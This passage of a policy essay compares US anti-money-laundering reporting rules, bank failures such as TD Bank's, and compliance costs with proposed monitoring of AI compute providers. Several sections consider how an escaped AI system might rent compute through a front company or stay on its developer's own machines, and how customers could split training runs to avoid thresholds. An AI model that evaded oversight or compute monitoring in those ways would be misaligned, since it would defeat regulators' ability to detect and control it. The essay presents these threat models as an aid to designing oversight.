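American regulators have tried to reduce needless reports without reducing the legal duty. In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators published answers to four common questions about SARs, in response to what the law firm Davis Polk (2025) calls longtime industry requests. Three of the points were:

- A cash transaction near $10,000 does not require a SAR unless the bank has reason to suspect structuring.
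- A bank does not have to conduct a separate review after filing a SAR to see whether the activity has continued. America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements* traces such reviews to a FinCEN suggestion in 2000 that institutions report continuing activity at least every 90 days.
- A bank does not have to write down its reasons for deciding against a SAR.

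The last point affects the incentive that Takáts describes. Recording a decision not to file takes an analyst's time. Removing that work makes filing more burdensome relative to not filing, much as a small charge for each report would. But a cautious bank may keep writing the notes, because it would want them if an examiner later questioned the decision.

FinCEN (2025) said the answers would let institutions focus on the work most useful to law enforcement. The answers did not change the underlying legal requirements, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* points out, so the penalty for missing a case is the same as before. FinCEN's count of SARs for fiscal 2025 ends just before the guidance came out, so it does not reflect the guidance's effect.

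In September 2026 the same regulators also clarified that, despite the secrecy of SARs, a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money. Harbour Tile's bank could ask the owner what the $48,000 was for. Honest customers could clear up some suspicions before the bank filed a report, although a launderer could prepare a false explanation.

### The proposals of 2026

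On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed a wider change, which its *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as a fundamental reform. Banks would have more freedom to move staff and money from low-risk to high-risk customers. Once a bank had set up its compliance programme properly, regulators would generally penalise it only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out, not for an isolated or technical mistake, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*.

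Three other banking regulators joined the April proposal. In July, the Federal Reserve published a matching proposal that also emphasized systemic flaws (Campbell, 2026, *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation*).

In the model, the change would lower the expected fine for one missed case while keeping a large penalty for a bank that hardly monitors. Takáts recommends something close to this. FinCEN expects less unnecessary work for banks and better results for law enforcement.

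Lawyers and compliance specialists are less sure that banks will behave differently. McGuireWoods' *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) notes that FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the agency would act against "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". The proposal would write into the regulations an existing policy under which banks filed defensively. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* objects that terms such as "effective" and "significant or systemic failure" are imprecise, and notes that FinCEN itself asks the public whether they need clarifying. K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* argues that the effect will depend as much on how supervisors apply the rule as on its text.

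Compliance Alliance describes the new limit as applying to action under the programme rule, but the duty to file SARs is in a separate regulation. A bank's lawyers might therefore still advise it to report doubtful cases, especially if they feared examiners would treat ten missed reports as evidence of a systemic failure.

The changes were still proposals when Morrison Foerster reviewed them on 26 October 2026, and regulators appear not to have issued final rules by early December. Once the final FinCEN rule was issued, banks would have 12 months before it applied to them. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the FATF and two other international bodies have concluded that the United States is falling short in fighting money laundering. Opponents of lighter enforcement can now cite that conclusion.

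### Penalties and feedback for compute providers

The Bank of Boston case supports Egan and Heim's call for heavy penalties from the start, at least for reports that depend on a fixed threshold. If a provider must report every training run above 10²⁶ operations, an auditor can tell from the billing records whether a report was due. The provider gains nothing by reporting smaller runs, so a large fine should not lead to excessive reporting.

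Reports based on suspicion are different, because providers would have reason to file them defensively if a law fined them heavily whenever a customer turned out to be dangerous, protected them from any consequence of a needless report and gave them no feedback on the results. Egan and Heim would reserve the heavy penalties for deliberate violations. This would help if the law defined "deliberate" more narrowly than banking law defines "willful".

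Automation would make the problem worse, because a provider's software could fill in and send a report at almost no cost. If each report in the numerical example cost $1 instead of $100, a fine would have to exceed about $112,000 to make monitoring worthwhile. But any fine above about $89,000 would lead the provider to report every case, so no fine would produce useful reports. Charging for reports would solve this in principle, but it could discourage a provider from reporting an escaped AI system. Requiring a named employee to explain each suspicion in writing, much as Italy now expects of its banks, would also make needless reports more expensive. In an emergency, the employee could phone first and write the explanation afterwards.

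Providers could also state in each report how confident they are and what evidence they have. Investigators could then start with the strongest cases, which the government in Takáts's model cannot do. To keep providers honest, the regulator would have to compare their confidence ratings with the outcomes and tell them the results. If a provider learned that climate models had caused most of its alerts about power use, it could correct its software. In Takáts's model, a more accurate signal lowers the minimum useful fine and raises the maximum, so feedback would also give the regulator more room for error when it sets the fine.

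Regulators could test monitoring directly instead of waiting for a disaster. An inspector might rent chips through a front company, run a job that breaks the stated terms and see whether the provider notices. Other test customers could run harmless but unusual jobs, and the regulator could count needless reports about them against the provider. Providers would then have a reason to avoid both missing misuse and reporting harmless jobs. Such tests would be expensive for the largest training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for months, but feasible for smaller misuse such as running unauthorised copies of a model.

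Lawmakers who fear a catastrophe may still want enormous fines for every missed case. Over-reporting would do little harm if the scheme covered only a few dozen very large customers, because investigators could examine every report. They could not do that if the scheme looked for an escaped AI system among thousands of ordinary customers, and enormous fines could prompt so many reports that investigators would miss the one that mattered.

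## What does monitoring miss, and how do people adapt to it?

Banks cannot measure what share of laundering they miss, so people usually quote instead the share of criminals' earnings that the authorities confiscate, which is about 1 per cent or less. Studies of tighter rules suggest that some launderers respond by moving their money elsewhere, and court cases show that some banks hardly look for laundered money.

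### How Europol arrived at 1.1 per cent

Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), a survey by the European Union's police agency, concludes that criminals in the EU keep 98.9 per cent of their profits. Europol calculated this in four steps:

1. It asked national asset recovery offices what they had seized or frozen in 2010–2014, and what the courts had finally confiscated. Twenty-one offices gave figures for seizures and 15 for confiscations.
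2. It dropped the highest and lowest figures and averaged the rest. This gave €96.3 million seized and €38.8 million confiscated per country per year.
3. It expressed these averages as shares of national income (0.018 and 0.009 per cent) and assumed that the same shares held for the whole EU. The totals were about €2.4 billion seized and €1.2 billion confiscated a year.
4. It divided the totals by €110 billion, a research project's estimate of what illegal markets in the EU earn each year. The results were 2.2 per cent seized and 1.1 per cent confiscated.

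Dropping the highest figures in step 2 makes a large difference to the estimate. In every year of the survey, at least one office reported confiscating more than €1.4 billion, which is above Europol's estimate for the entire EU. The highest figures average €2.2 billion a year, so one office's figure would equal 2 per cent of the €110 billion. Europol had reason to be cautious, because some offices had reported everything they held instead of what they took in a year, but the true share could be double the published one.

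The €110 billion estimate is at least as uncertain. It equals 0.9 per cent of the EU's national income, while the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put criminal proceeds at 3.6 per cent of world income. At that rate, the same €1.2 billion would be about 0.25 per cent of criminal earnings in the EU. Europol itself warns that many such estimates are "mythical numbers", a phrase from the criminologist Peter Reuter. The European Commission still repeated the shares in 2020, rounded to 2 and 1 per cent, according to Wahl's *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* (2020).

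Even a perfect version of this calculation would not give the share of launderers that banks miss. Suppose banks report 60 of 100 launderers, the police have time to investigate 10 of those, and courts confiscate money from two. The banks have missed 40 per cent of the launderers, but 98 per cent keep their money. Criminals also spend some of their earnings in cash or put them into further crimes, so part of the €110 billion never reaches a bank. Some seized money goes back to victims before the final court decision, so Europol's confiscation figures leave it out.

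### Pol's 0.1 per cent

Ronald Pol's much-cited paper *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) concludes that anti-money-laundering controls have less than 0.1 per cent impact on criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the calculation behind this figure, in which authorities intercept about $3 billion a year of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds worldwide.

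Most of the gap between Pol's figure and Europol's comes from the estimate of criminal earnings. The EU had about a quarter of the world's income, so its share of Pol's $3 trillion would be about $750 billion, roughly six times the €110 billion that Europol used. Neither estimate is reliable enough to show which percentage is closer to the truth. Both support the conclusion that authorities recover very little, since even five times Pol's $3 billion would be only 0.5 per cent of the $3 trillion.

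The controls could have a larger effect on crime than the $3 billion suggests. A drug dealer who gives up laundering through a bank adds nothing to that figure, and neither does one who goes to prison after spending the money. Pol concedes that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings "cannot be definitive". His more basic complaint is that governments never set a measurable target for reducing crime, so they have no standard for judging the system a success.

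Three scholars of financial crime, Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday, had reached a similar view in 2018. They examined the evaluations that the FATF, the international standard-setter, carries out in each country. In a passage that Pol quotes, they say these bear little resemblance to evaluation as social scientists understand it, which measures "how well an intervention does in achieving its goals". They argued that the system could not be properly evaluated without better data. Pol cites them as allies, but their argument also applies to Pol's own percentage, because measuring how badly the system fails would also require better data.

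Better data would help only if governments agreed on the goal. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, asks whether the problem is laundering itself or the crimes that produce the money. If a country catches more launderers while its drug trade stays the same size, the policy succeeds only by the first standard.

### Do the controls deter laundering?

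If monitoring made laundering riskier, we would expect launderers to charge their clients more. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive. They did find evidence that the system helps police build cases against criminal enterprises. This fits the American record, in which investigators use bank reports mostly to learn more about people they already suspect.

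Several studies have tried to isolate the effect of tighter rules. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) uses the FATF's evaluations as a natural experiment. The FATF evaluates each country about once a decade and fixes the order well in advance, so a country's turn does not depend on whether its crime is rising. Countries make more than 85 per cent of their improvements in the three years after an evaluation report. The researchers could therefore compare recently evaluated countries with others.

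Recorded cases of money laundering rose by 31 per cent in the evaluated countries relative to the others, or by 37 per cent in another version of the paper. The researchers found no measurable change in drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over the following four years. They warn that this does not prove failure. Crime statistics are noisy, four years may be too short, and better policing can raise recorded crimes while the true number falls. The rise in laundering cases is also weak evidence about the miss rate. If a country had been catching two launderers in every 100, a 31 per cent increase would mean it now caught fewer than three.

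*Drug Money and Bank Lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2020) gives clearer evidence that criminals respond. After Colombia tightened its rules, bank deposits grew more slowly in municipalities that were more exposed to the drug trade, as measured by earlier cocaine seizures. The slowdown began only about 18 months after the policy did, when prosecutors started to receive many more laundering cases. This delay suggests that enforcement had more effect than the publication of the rules. The deposit data can't show whether crime fell or criminals only moved their money out of the banks.

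Colella, Maskus and Peri (2024), in *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations*, looked for money that had moved after Caribbean financial centres tightened their rules around 2009. They used leaked records such as the Panama Papers to identify American counties whose residents and companies had links to those centres, and compared them with other counties.

After 2009, the number of businesses grew faster in the linked counties, rising by about 2 per cent for every 10 per cent fall in offshore links. The effect was stronger among small firms, in trades with a high risk of laundering, and in areas with heavy drug trafficking. More property sales were also in cash. The researchers infer that criminals had replaced some offshore accounts with front companies, which are real businesses that also disguise dirty money. They found no such shift in the investments of listed companies,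 which counts against the explanation that ordinary firms were rearranging their taxes.

The evidence is indirect, because nobody identified the front companies. If the inference is right, the Caribbean rules had an effect and probably made laundering more expensive, since criminals had preferred the offshore route while it was open. But the extra cost may have been tiny. A launderer who used to get back 75 cents of each dirty dollar and now gets 74 has stopped using one channel but has little more reason to give up crime. The FATF also found, in its own study of many countries, that strong compliance did not necessarily reduce illegal activity, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

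Compute monitoring could produce the same false comfort. If a scheme covered only the largest cloud companies, some of the work it was meant to find might move to smaller providers, other countries or privately owned chips. Alerts at the monitored companies would then fall even though the total amount of dangerous work had not changed. A regulator would need information from outside the scheme, such as records of chip sales, to tell whether the work had stopped or moved.

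### Splitting transactions to stay below the threshold

In 1986 Congress banned structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid the report required above $10,000. The ban applies whether or not the money comes from crime, but the offence depends on intent. A shop that takes in $9,000 a day can legally deposit it daily, but a customer who splits $18,000 into smaller deposits to avoid the report commits an offence. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors also had to prove that the customer knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

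The offence gives banks a pattern to look for and prosecutors a charge they can bring without tracing the money to a crime. It can also catch people who earned their money honestly and only want to avoid paperwork. In 2019 Congress restricted the tax agency's power to seize money in such cases.

Another response is to lower the threshold where the risk is high. In September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order that requires money-transfer and similar businesses along the south-western border to report cash transactions of $1,000 to $10,000, according to Morrison Foerster. The renewed order dropped counties in California and Arizona, and now covers specific ZIP codes in Texas and New Mexico instead of whole counties. A lower threshold makes it more work to split transactions, but it also catches many ordinary customers, and the authorities have kept reducing the area it covers.

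The compute equivalent is splitting work among several accounts or providers. A provider can address splitting among its own accounts by adding up usage for each beneficial owner instead of each account. It could see what a customer rents from other companies only if providers exchanged information, as Egan and Heim propose.

The period over which a provider counts computing use also matters. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a customer's total builds up over months, whereas the total for the cash threshold resets every day. But this means that modest customers eventually reach the threshold too. A company that keeps 2,000 H100 chips busy would reach 10²⁶ operations in a little under five years, even if it never trained a large model. A regulator could avoid this by counting only the last 12 months, but a slow enough project would then stay below the threshold.

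Lawmakers could also make it an offence to split a training run in order to avoid a report. Prosecutors could then act on proof that a customer split a run for this purpose, without having to show that the resulting model was dangerous. Honest customers might still need protection, since developers have good reasons to use more than one provider, such as price and a shortage of chips.

### Companies that hide their owners

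A bank that adds up transactions perfectly can still miss money laundering if it doesn't know that two companies have the same owner. Until recently most American states let people form a company without telling any authority who owned it. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, was meant to change this by making companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN.

FinCEN began collecting the information in early 2024 and planned to open the register to users in five phases. Lawsuits soon challenged the act, and two courts paused the reporting deadlines. In March 2025 FinCEN issued a temporary rule that exempted all American companies, which lifted the requirement for about 99 per cent of the entities that had been required to report. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, only certain companies formed abroad and registered to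 do business in the United States must still report, and they need to name only their non-American owners.

Investigators had little chance to show what a full register could do. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) found the following:

- FinCEN gave six federal law enforcement agencies access in a pilot, and three of them later left it.
- The six agencies' searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low through March 2026.
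- FinCEN was processing access requests from 22 more federal agencies in August 2025, but largely paused this work in December.

FinCEN attributes the decline in searches to the lawsuits, changes to the programme and the exemption. The exemption can't have started the decline, because it came five months later. Low use is weak evidence that ownership information is worthless to investigators. Few agencies could search the register, and after March 2025 it collected no information about nearly all the companies investigators might want to look up.

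Without a register, banks have no official record to compare with what a new customer tells them about its owners. A launderer then has to convince only the bank, instead of telling the same lie to both the bank and the government.

A front company creates the same difficulty for a compute provider. The January 2024 draft rule would have required providers to identify foreign customers, so an American company with a hidden foreign owner might have passed as domestic. The November 2026 licensing rule requires data centres to investigate indirect ownership, but FinCEN's register can no longer help them find a Chinese parent behind an American company. The problem would be worse if an AI system had escaped its operators and was renting compute through a company that a human helper had set up, because the company's papers might be genuine and name a real person as owner.

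The spot checks that Egan and Heim propose would help here, because investigators could find out whether a customer has the staff and premises its stated project would need, without relying on ownership papers. The checks would work best for customers that rent thousands of chips, because a genuine business of that size is hard to imitate. They would work least well for the small accounts that an escaped system might use.

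### TD Bank left 92 per cent of its volume unmonitored

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024. IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a copy of the prosecutors' announcement, states that 92 per cent of the bank's transaction volume went unmonitored from 1 January 2018 to 12 April 2024. The unmonitored transactions were worth about $18.3 trillion.

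The bank had intentionally not monitored domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries many American salaries and bill payments. It also did not monitor most cheques and numerous other kinds of transaction. From at least 2014 until late 2022, it added no new patterns for its software to look for and made no material changes to the old ones. During that time it introduced Zelle, a service for quick payments between individuals, without making sure the software covered it.

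Good software could have done little for this bank. Suppose it caught 80 per cent of the laundering in the payments it examined, and laundering was spread evenly by value. With only 8 per cent of the volume monitored, the bank would have caught 6.4 per cent of the laundering. Its precision could still have looked normal, because precision depends only on the software's alerts. The laundering was probably not spread evenly, however. Employees described the bank as an "easy target" for the "bad guys", and criminals who discovered this would have sent it more business.

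The bank did not fix its monitoring because executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget was not to increase from year to year even as profits and risks grew. According to FinCEN, the bank knowingly spent about a tenth as much on its anti-laundering programme as comparable banks did. The two managers in charge of the programme listed keeping it within flat costs as an "accomplishment" in their annual self-assessments. In 2016 the head of the investigations unit reported that it was more than a dozen employees short, but recommended waiting before hiring. The unit had large backlogs of alerts until 2019, the year the same manager was promoted to run the whole American programme.

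FinCEN penalised the bank in 2013 for failing to report transactions in a large Ponzi scheme. Over the next decade, its regulators and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring. By 2022 the number of alerts was rising, but the programme had fewer staff than in 2020. The bank nearly doubled the staff in the six months to May 2024, when the investigations were already under way.

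**What got through.** Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. (Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* gives the sum as $670 billion, a thousand times too much.) The networks took advantage of different weaknesses:

- One network processed more than $470 million, largely as cash deposits into accounts in other people's names. Its operators gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The deposits were well above $10,000, but the bank's reports did not identify the person who brought in the money.
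- A jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell companies' accounts before the bank reported it.
- Another scheme deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia. Five employees helped by issuing dozens of cards, and took part in laundering about $39 million.

Staff noticed at least some of this. One manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL", according to Fortune (2024). Branch employees are supposed to report their suspicions to the investigators, but the bank told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. It also let more than $5 billion move through accounts it had already decided to close.

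FinCEN describes another Ponzi scheme, with enough detail to estimate how much the bank's monitoring missed. More than 3,000 transactions worth over $300 million passed through the bank between 2018 and 2023. The bank began reporting them only after a law enforcement inquiry in 2021, and those first reports covered about 1 per cent of the suspicious activity. In 2024, after being forced to review past activity, it reported about 98 per cent of the transactions. Nearly half of them involved cheques, which its software had not been monitoring.

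The bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to fail to file accurate currency transaction reports and to fail to maintain a proper anti-laundering programme. In the criminal case, it agreed to pay a $1.43 billion fine and forfeit $452 million. FinCEN imposed a record $1.3 billion penalty for violations that included wilfully failing to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. Two banking regulators also took action. OCC's *Consent Order* (2024), from the bank's main federal regulator, cites violations of the rules on anti-laundering programmes, reports of currency and suspicious transactions, and customer checks. The authorities counted some payments towards more than one penalty, and Fortune puts the combined total at $3.1 billion.

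The bank also had to accept an independent monitor for three years and a limit on its assets. In dealing with FinCEN, it admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest.

The penalties equalled about 16 months of the bank's American profits at the 2023 rate of $2.3 billion a year. That is severe, but they came ten years after the failures began. Reuter says that criminal prosecutions are rare and that investigations last long enough for executives to change jobs. The managers who save the money may therefore never face the consequences. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) adds, from Nazzari and Reuter's review, that nearly every large American and western European bank has paid fines over laundering. Studies have found that these fines have little effect on share prices, and that any effect is positive.

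### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

At Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, the problem was concentrated in a small branch in Estonia. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion passed through the accounts of the branch's non-resident customers, many of whom were from Russia and other former Soviet countries. In 2018, an investigation commissioned by the bank found that a large part of the payments was suspicious.

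The branch had its own computer system, so head office could not monitor its customers as it monitored others. Those customers were also very profitable. An employee, Howard Wilkinson, warned managers in 2013, but the bank took about two more years to end the business. In December 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to commit bank fraud by misleading American banks about the branch's customers and controls. It agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

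### When the compute provider is the problem

Compute providers would face the same temptation to keep a profitable customer. A single developer of frontier models can account for a large share of a cloud company's revenue, and the provider may also own part of the developer, as Amazon owns part of Anthropic and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. Such a provider would lose a lot by cutting the developer off, so it might prefer not to examine the developer's activity closely.

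A scheme that checks customers would also miss the computing that companies do on their own machines. This includes the models that Google and other cloud companies train on their own chips, and the work of any AI developer that owns its data centres. If an AI system escaped its operators' control but stayed on the company's own machines, there might be no new customer, payment or rental record to examine. Transaction monitoring offers no good solution to this problem, since even at TD Bank the money belonged to someone other than the bank.

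Several safeguards that researchers have proposed for compute would depend less on the provider's goodwill. Egan and Heim suggest rewarding employees who report violations, but this would help only if the reports went to someone outside the company. Wilkinson's warning went to the managers responsible for the branch's business. Meters on the chips would cover a provider's own work as well as its customers'. Public traces could reveal a private data centre, though not what is running inside it.

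Regulators could start with a simpler measure, the share of a provider's compute that its monitoring covers. Establishing that TD Bank had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume unmonitored did not require identifying any launderers. An auditor could compare all the chip-hours in a data centre with the chip-hours that the monitoring system examined, including the provider's own work and that of its largest customers. The comparison would show which uses of the data centre went unmonitored, but not how many dangerous jobs the system had missed. TD Bank's regulators raised concerns for years before they imposed serious penalties, so the audit would need a deadline for closing any gap and an automatic consequence for missing it.

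## What does monitoring cost, and who bears the cost?

American banks and credit unions spend about $3.7 billion to $5.4 billion a year on anti-money-laundering compliance, by the latest official estimate. Small banks spend a larger share of their budgets on it than big ones do. Some customers lose out too, because a bank can save money by turning away people and companies that would need a lot of checking.

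### What eleven banks spent

The most detailed figures come from GAO's 2020 study, which estimated what 11 banks and credit unions of very different sizes spent in 2018 on staff time, software and outside contractors. The estimates leave out fines and overheads such as office space.

Total compliance costs ranged from about $14,000 at a tiny credit union to about $21 million at one of the two largest banks. Compliance took an average of about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest institutions and about 0.6 per cent at the three largest. One reason is that small institutions still do by hand some of the work that large ones have automated. One small credit union manually searched its records for each name on the 28 lists of suspects that FinCEN sent out in 2018. This took about eight hours per list and accounted for roughly a third of its compliance costs. Most of the other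 institutions had software that did the job in an hour or less.

GAO warns that 11 banks cannot represent the whole industry. It also didn't assess how good their programmes were, so a low figure could reflect efficiency or the kind of neglect behind TD Bank's low costs.

Checking customers' identities and assessing their risk accounted for 29 per cent of the cost on average, and work on SARs for 25 per cent. CTRs accounted for only about 3 per cent, although the banks filed more than 14 of them for every SAR. The American Bankers Association's *Bank Secrecy Act Reform* calls for a CTR threshold of at least $30,000, one of the changes the banking lobby wants most. On these figures, even abolishing CTRs altogether would save a typical bank about 3 per cent of its direct compliance costs, plus some spending on software. A bank with many cash businesses as customers would save more. At one of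 the 11 banks, CTRs accounted for about 20 per cent of the cost.

### What one suspicious activity report costs

The average cost per SAR at the 11 banks ranged from $309 to $17,773. The bank with the highest average filed two SARs in the year, both about possible fraud against older customers, and each took around 80 hours. The bank with the lowest average mostly reported structuring, and those reports took its staff less than two hours each.

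Multiplying each bank's average cost per SAR by the number it filed gives a total of about $8.6 million for 10,775 SARs, or roughly $800 each. The two largest banks filed 97 per cent of the SARs, so the $800 mainly reflects their costs. It includes staff time spent on alerts that did not lead to a SAR, but excludes monitoring software, identity checks at account opening, and all overheads.

The Bank Policy Institute's survey of 19 large banks gives a much higher figure. The banks reported spending about $2.4 billion and employing more than 14,000 people on compliance. They filed 640,000 SARs, which works out to $3,750 per SAR, but the $2.4 billion covered everything the law requires, including identity checks, training and CTRs. The same crude division gives a similar result for the two largest banks GAO studied.

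| Calculation | Cost per SAR | What the money paid for |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 11 banks | about $800 | Staff and contractors working on alerts, investigations and SARs |
| GAO, two largest banks | about $3,400 | All direct compliance costs |
| Bank Policy Institute, 19 banks | about $3,750 | All reported compliance costs |

The two sources therefore disagree much less than the gap between $800 and $3,750 implies. The lower figure is the better guide to the cost of an extra report, because a bank doesn't need new software to file one more SAR.

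FinCEN and the banks also disagree about how long a SAR takes. FinCEN's official estimate is 1.98 hours per SAR. In a letter to FinCEN, the Bank Policy Institute (2024) and four other trade groups cited a survey of 15 banks that gave 21.41 hours. FinCEN's figure leaves out the monitoring system and all the work done before an alert becomes a case, because FinCEN lacked the data to include them. FinCEN kept its estimate and replied that the survey's results were unlikely to apply to other institutions.

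Both sides are partly right. The 15 banks each had at least $100 billion in assets, and GAO's range shows how much the work varies. But GAO also found that completing and filing the form made up only about 7 per cent of the cost of SAR work, while monitoring and investigation made up 83 per cent, so an estimate that excludes the review of alerts leaves out a large part of the work.

GAO's figures also give a rough idea of what a false alert costs. One community bank spent about $37,000 reviewing about 7,000 alerts, investigating 60 and filing nine SARs. That is a little over $5 per alert, even with the investigations included, or about eight minutes of work at $40 an hour.

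### National totals

FinCEN (2026) published the official cost estimate with its April proposal to reform compliance programmes. The estimated average is about $598,700 a year per bank or credit union, and the median is $414,300. FinCEN extrapolated from GAO's 11 banks and a 2018 report on community banks by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The national total therefore depends partly on a sample that GAO said could not be generalised, and FinCEN calls the public data scarce. FinCEN also estimates that reporting and record-keeping alone cost more than $6 billion across every kind of business the law covers.

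The best-known totals are far larger. Anthony writes that financial institutions spend $59 billion a year complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, more than ten times the official figure for banks. The number comes from a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software. It shouldn't be quoted as the cost of one American law, because the company's headline total of $61 billion is for "financial crime compliance" in the United States and Canada together (Mayer Brown, 2025). Financial crime compliance is broader than the Bank Secrecy Act and usually includes sanctions screening. Screening can explain only a little of the gap with the official figure, however, since the Bank Policy Institute's members spent just $173 million on sanctions compliance, about 7 per cent on top of their other costs. The LexisNexis figure also covers firms other than banks.

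Regulators have begun to ask for better data. In September 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, proposed a voluntary survey of what banks had spent in 2024. The draft includes questions about the share of the cost that comes from SARs and, separately, about anti-crime work that the law doesn't require. The Bank Policy Institute and The Clearing House Association (2025) commented that costs vary too much from year to year for one year of data to be enough, and that banks often use the same staff and software for anti-laundering and sanctions work, which makes the costs hard to separate. Another weakness is that banks with high costs have the most reason to answer the survey.

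FinCEN planned a matching survey of other financial businesses. In April 2026 the Treasury reduced it to a pilot among money services businesses, such as money-transfer firms and cheque cashers, according to Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026). No results from either survey appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### Customers who cost too much to keep

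Ten of the 11 banks in GAO's study charged customers no special fee for compliance. Some set their interest rates and account fees to cover general overheads, so all their customers paid a little toward compliance without knowing it. The government pays a small part of the total through FinCEN, whose budget is about $300 million.

A bank can also cut its costs by choosing customers who are cheaper to monitor. Suppose Harbour Tile's account earns its bank $400 a year, and its foreign payments lead the bank to file one SAR a year at a cost of $800. The account loses money even if every payment was for tiles. The bank could charge the company more, but closing the account is simpler and removes the risk of a penalty. The same arithmetic would apply to a charity that sends small sums to a war zone.

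All but the largest of GAO's 11 banks told the auditors that they had limited their services in some way to keep compliance costs down:

- At least six refused accounts to money services businesses.
- Five offered no online banking, or no way to open an account online, partly for this reason.
- At least three sold cashier's cheques and similar instruments only to people who already had an account.
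- One decided not to open a branch near a college campus, because monitoring its many international students would add risk and expense.

The students had done nothing suspicious. The bank avoided them as a group, and no report or database records that decision.

**Money-transfer firms.** GAO estimated from an earlier nationwide survey that between 22 and 43 per cent of American banks had money-transfer firms as customers in 2014–2016. About a third of those banks limited the number of such accounts because of the higher risk. Their most common reason was that rising compliance costs had made the accounts unprofitable. GAO cautions that these last two findings may not hold for banks in general.

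This is evidence that monitoring duties contribute to exclusion, but it relies on bankers' accounts of their own motives, and banks that want lighter rules have a reason to blame the rules. Some of the firms may also have been too small to interest a bank or too risky for a careful one. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to compare account closures at affected and unaffected banks before and after a duty became stricter.

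One credit union in GAO's study charged money services businesses a monthly fee towards the cost of monitoring them, including visits to their premises, instead of refusing to serve them. It had less than $200 million in assets but served so many of these businesses that it filed 17,691 currency transaction reports in a year, at about $3 each.

**Cannabis businesses.** Many American states license cannabis shops, but federal law bans the drug, so banks have to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) on customers whose trade is legal in their state. Sanneh (2026), in *Compliance burden key barrier to cannabis banking, GAO finds*, reports that banks described the cost of extra checks and SARs as a major barrier to serving these businesses. Banks' reluctance is linked unusually directly to the reporting duty here, because the trade itself triggers the reports, though the federal ban may also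 deter some banks on its own.

FinCEN accepts that badly designed compliance programmes unduly restrict access to banking for a "non-trivial" number of people. As an upper limit, it uses the 5.6 million households (4.2 per cent) that had no bank account in 2023. Most of them may have no account for other reasons, such as fees or distrust of banks. But the harm could still exceed this figure, which leaves out businesses and people who lost an account and found a worse one elsewhere.

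### How American regulators have responded

The regulators' main response is to give banks more freedom. FinCEN expects its April 2026 proposal to help people whom poorly designed programmes now shut out of banking. But the proposal could hurt some of them, because closer attention to high-risk customers would make their accounts more expensive for banks to keep.

FinCEN's November 2026 proposal to end repeat ownership checks would also save banks some work. According to an investor newsletter, *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026), FinCEN estimates that companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year at covered institutions, but gives no dollar figure for the savings. GAO found that opening a business account took over an hour of staff time on average, including the ownership check. Banks would save about 5.5 million hours a year if every opening were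 a repeat and the change saved a full hour each time, but the real saving must be much smaller. FDIC chairman Travis Hill (2026) welcomed the proposal because it would let banks focus on the greatest threats.

The same proposal could make banking harder for migrants who own businesses. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) lists immigration status among its subjects. Gayed reports that banks could ask about an owner's immigration status and right to work if they saw signs of risk. Banks would also no longer be able to accept the taxpayer number that the IRS gives to people who can't get a Social Security number, though a foreign owner could use a passport. The proposal is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so its effects can't be measured yet.

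Customers who lose an account often get no explanation, because banks aren't allowed to reveal that they have filed a SAR. On 2 September 2026 FinCEN and four banking regulators issued a joint statement on what banks may say. Morrison Foerster explains that the secrecy rule doesn't stop a bank from discussing the payments and documents behind a SAR. A bank may therefore tell a customer that it has delayed a payment, or restricted or closed an account, because of possible fraud.

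Harbour Tile's bank could tell the owner that it was closing the account because of concerns about the $48,000 transfer, as long as it didn't mention a report. The owner could then produce an invoice, or at least know what to explain to the next bank. But the statement doesn't change any legal requirement. Banks are still not required to explain, so a cautious bank can close the account without giving a reason.

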